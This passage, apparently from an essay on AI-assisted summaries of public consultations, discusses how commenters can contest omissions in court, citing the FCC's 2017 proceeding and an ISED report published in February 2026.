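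American commenters can contest the decision itself. Courts require agencies to respond to significant comments and can review whether an agency disregarded the record. If an AI tool dropped an important comment and the agency never answered it, the commenter could raise the omission in court. This protects commenters who know about the omission and can afford a lawyer. Omissions are hard to detect because agencies often answer "many commenters" at once. In its 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission unusually cited individual comments by number, so people could check whether it had answered theirs.

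A correction is most useful before anyone acts on the summary. ISED published its report in February 2026, four months before the government launched the strategy. That would have been enough time to invite the participants in the distrustful cluster to read six sentences and object to them.
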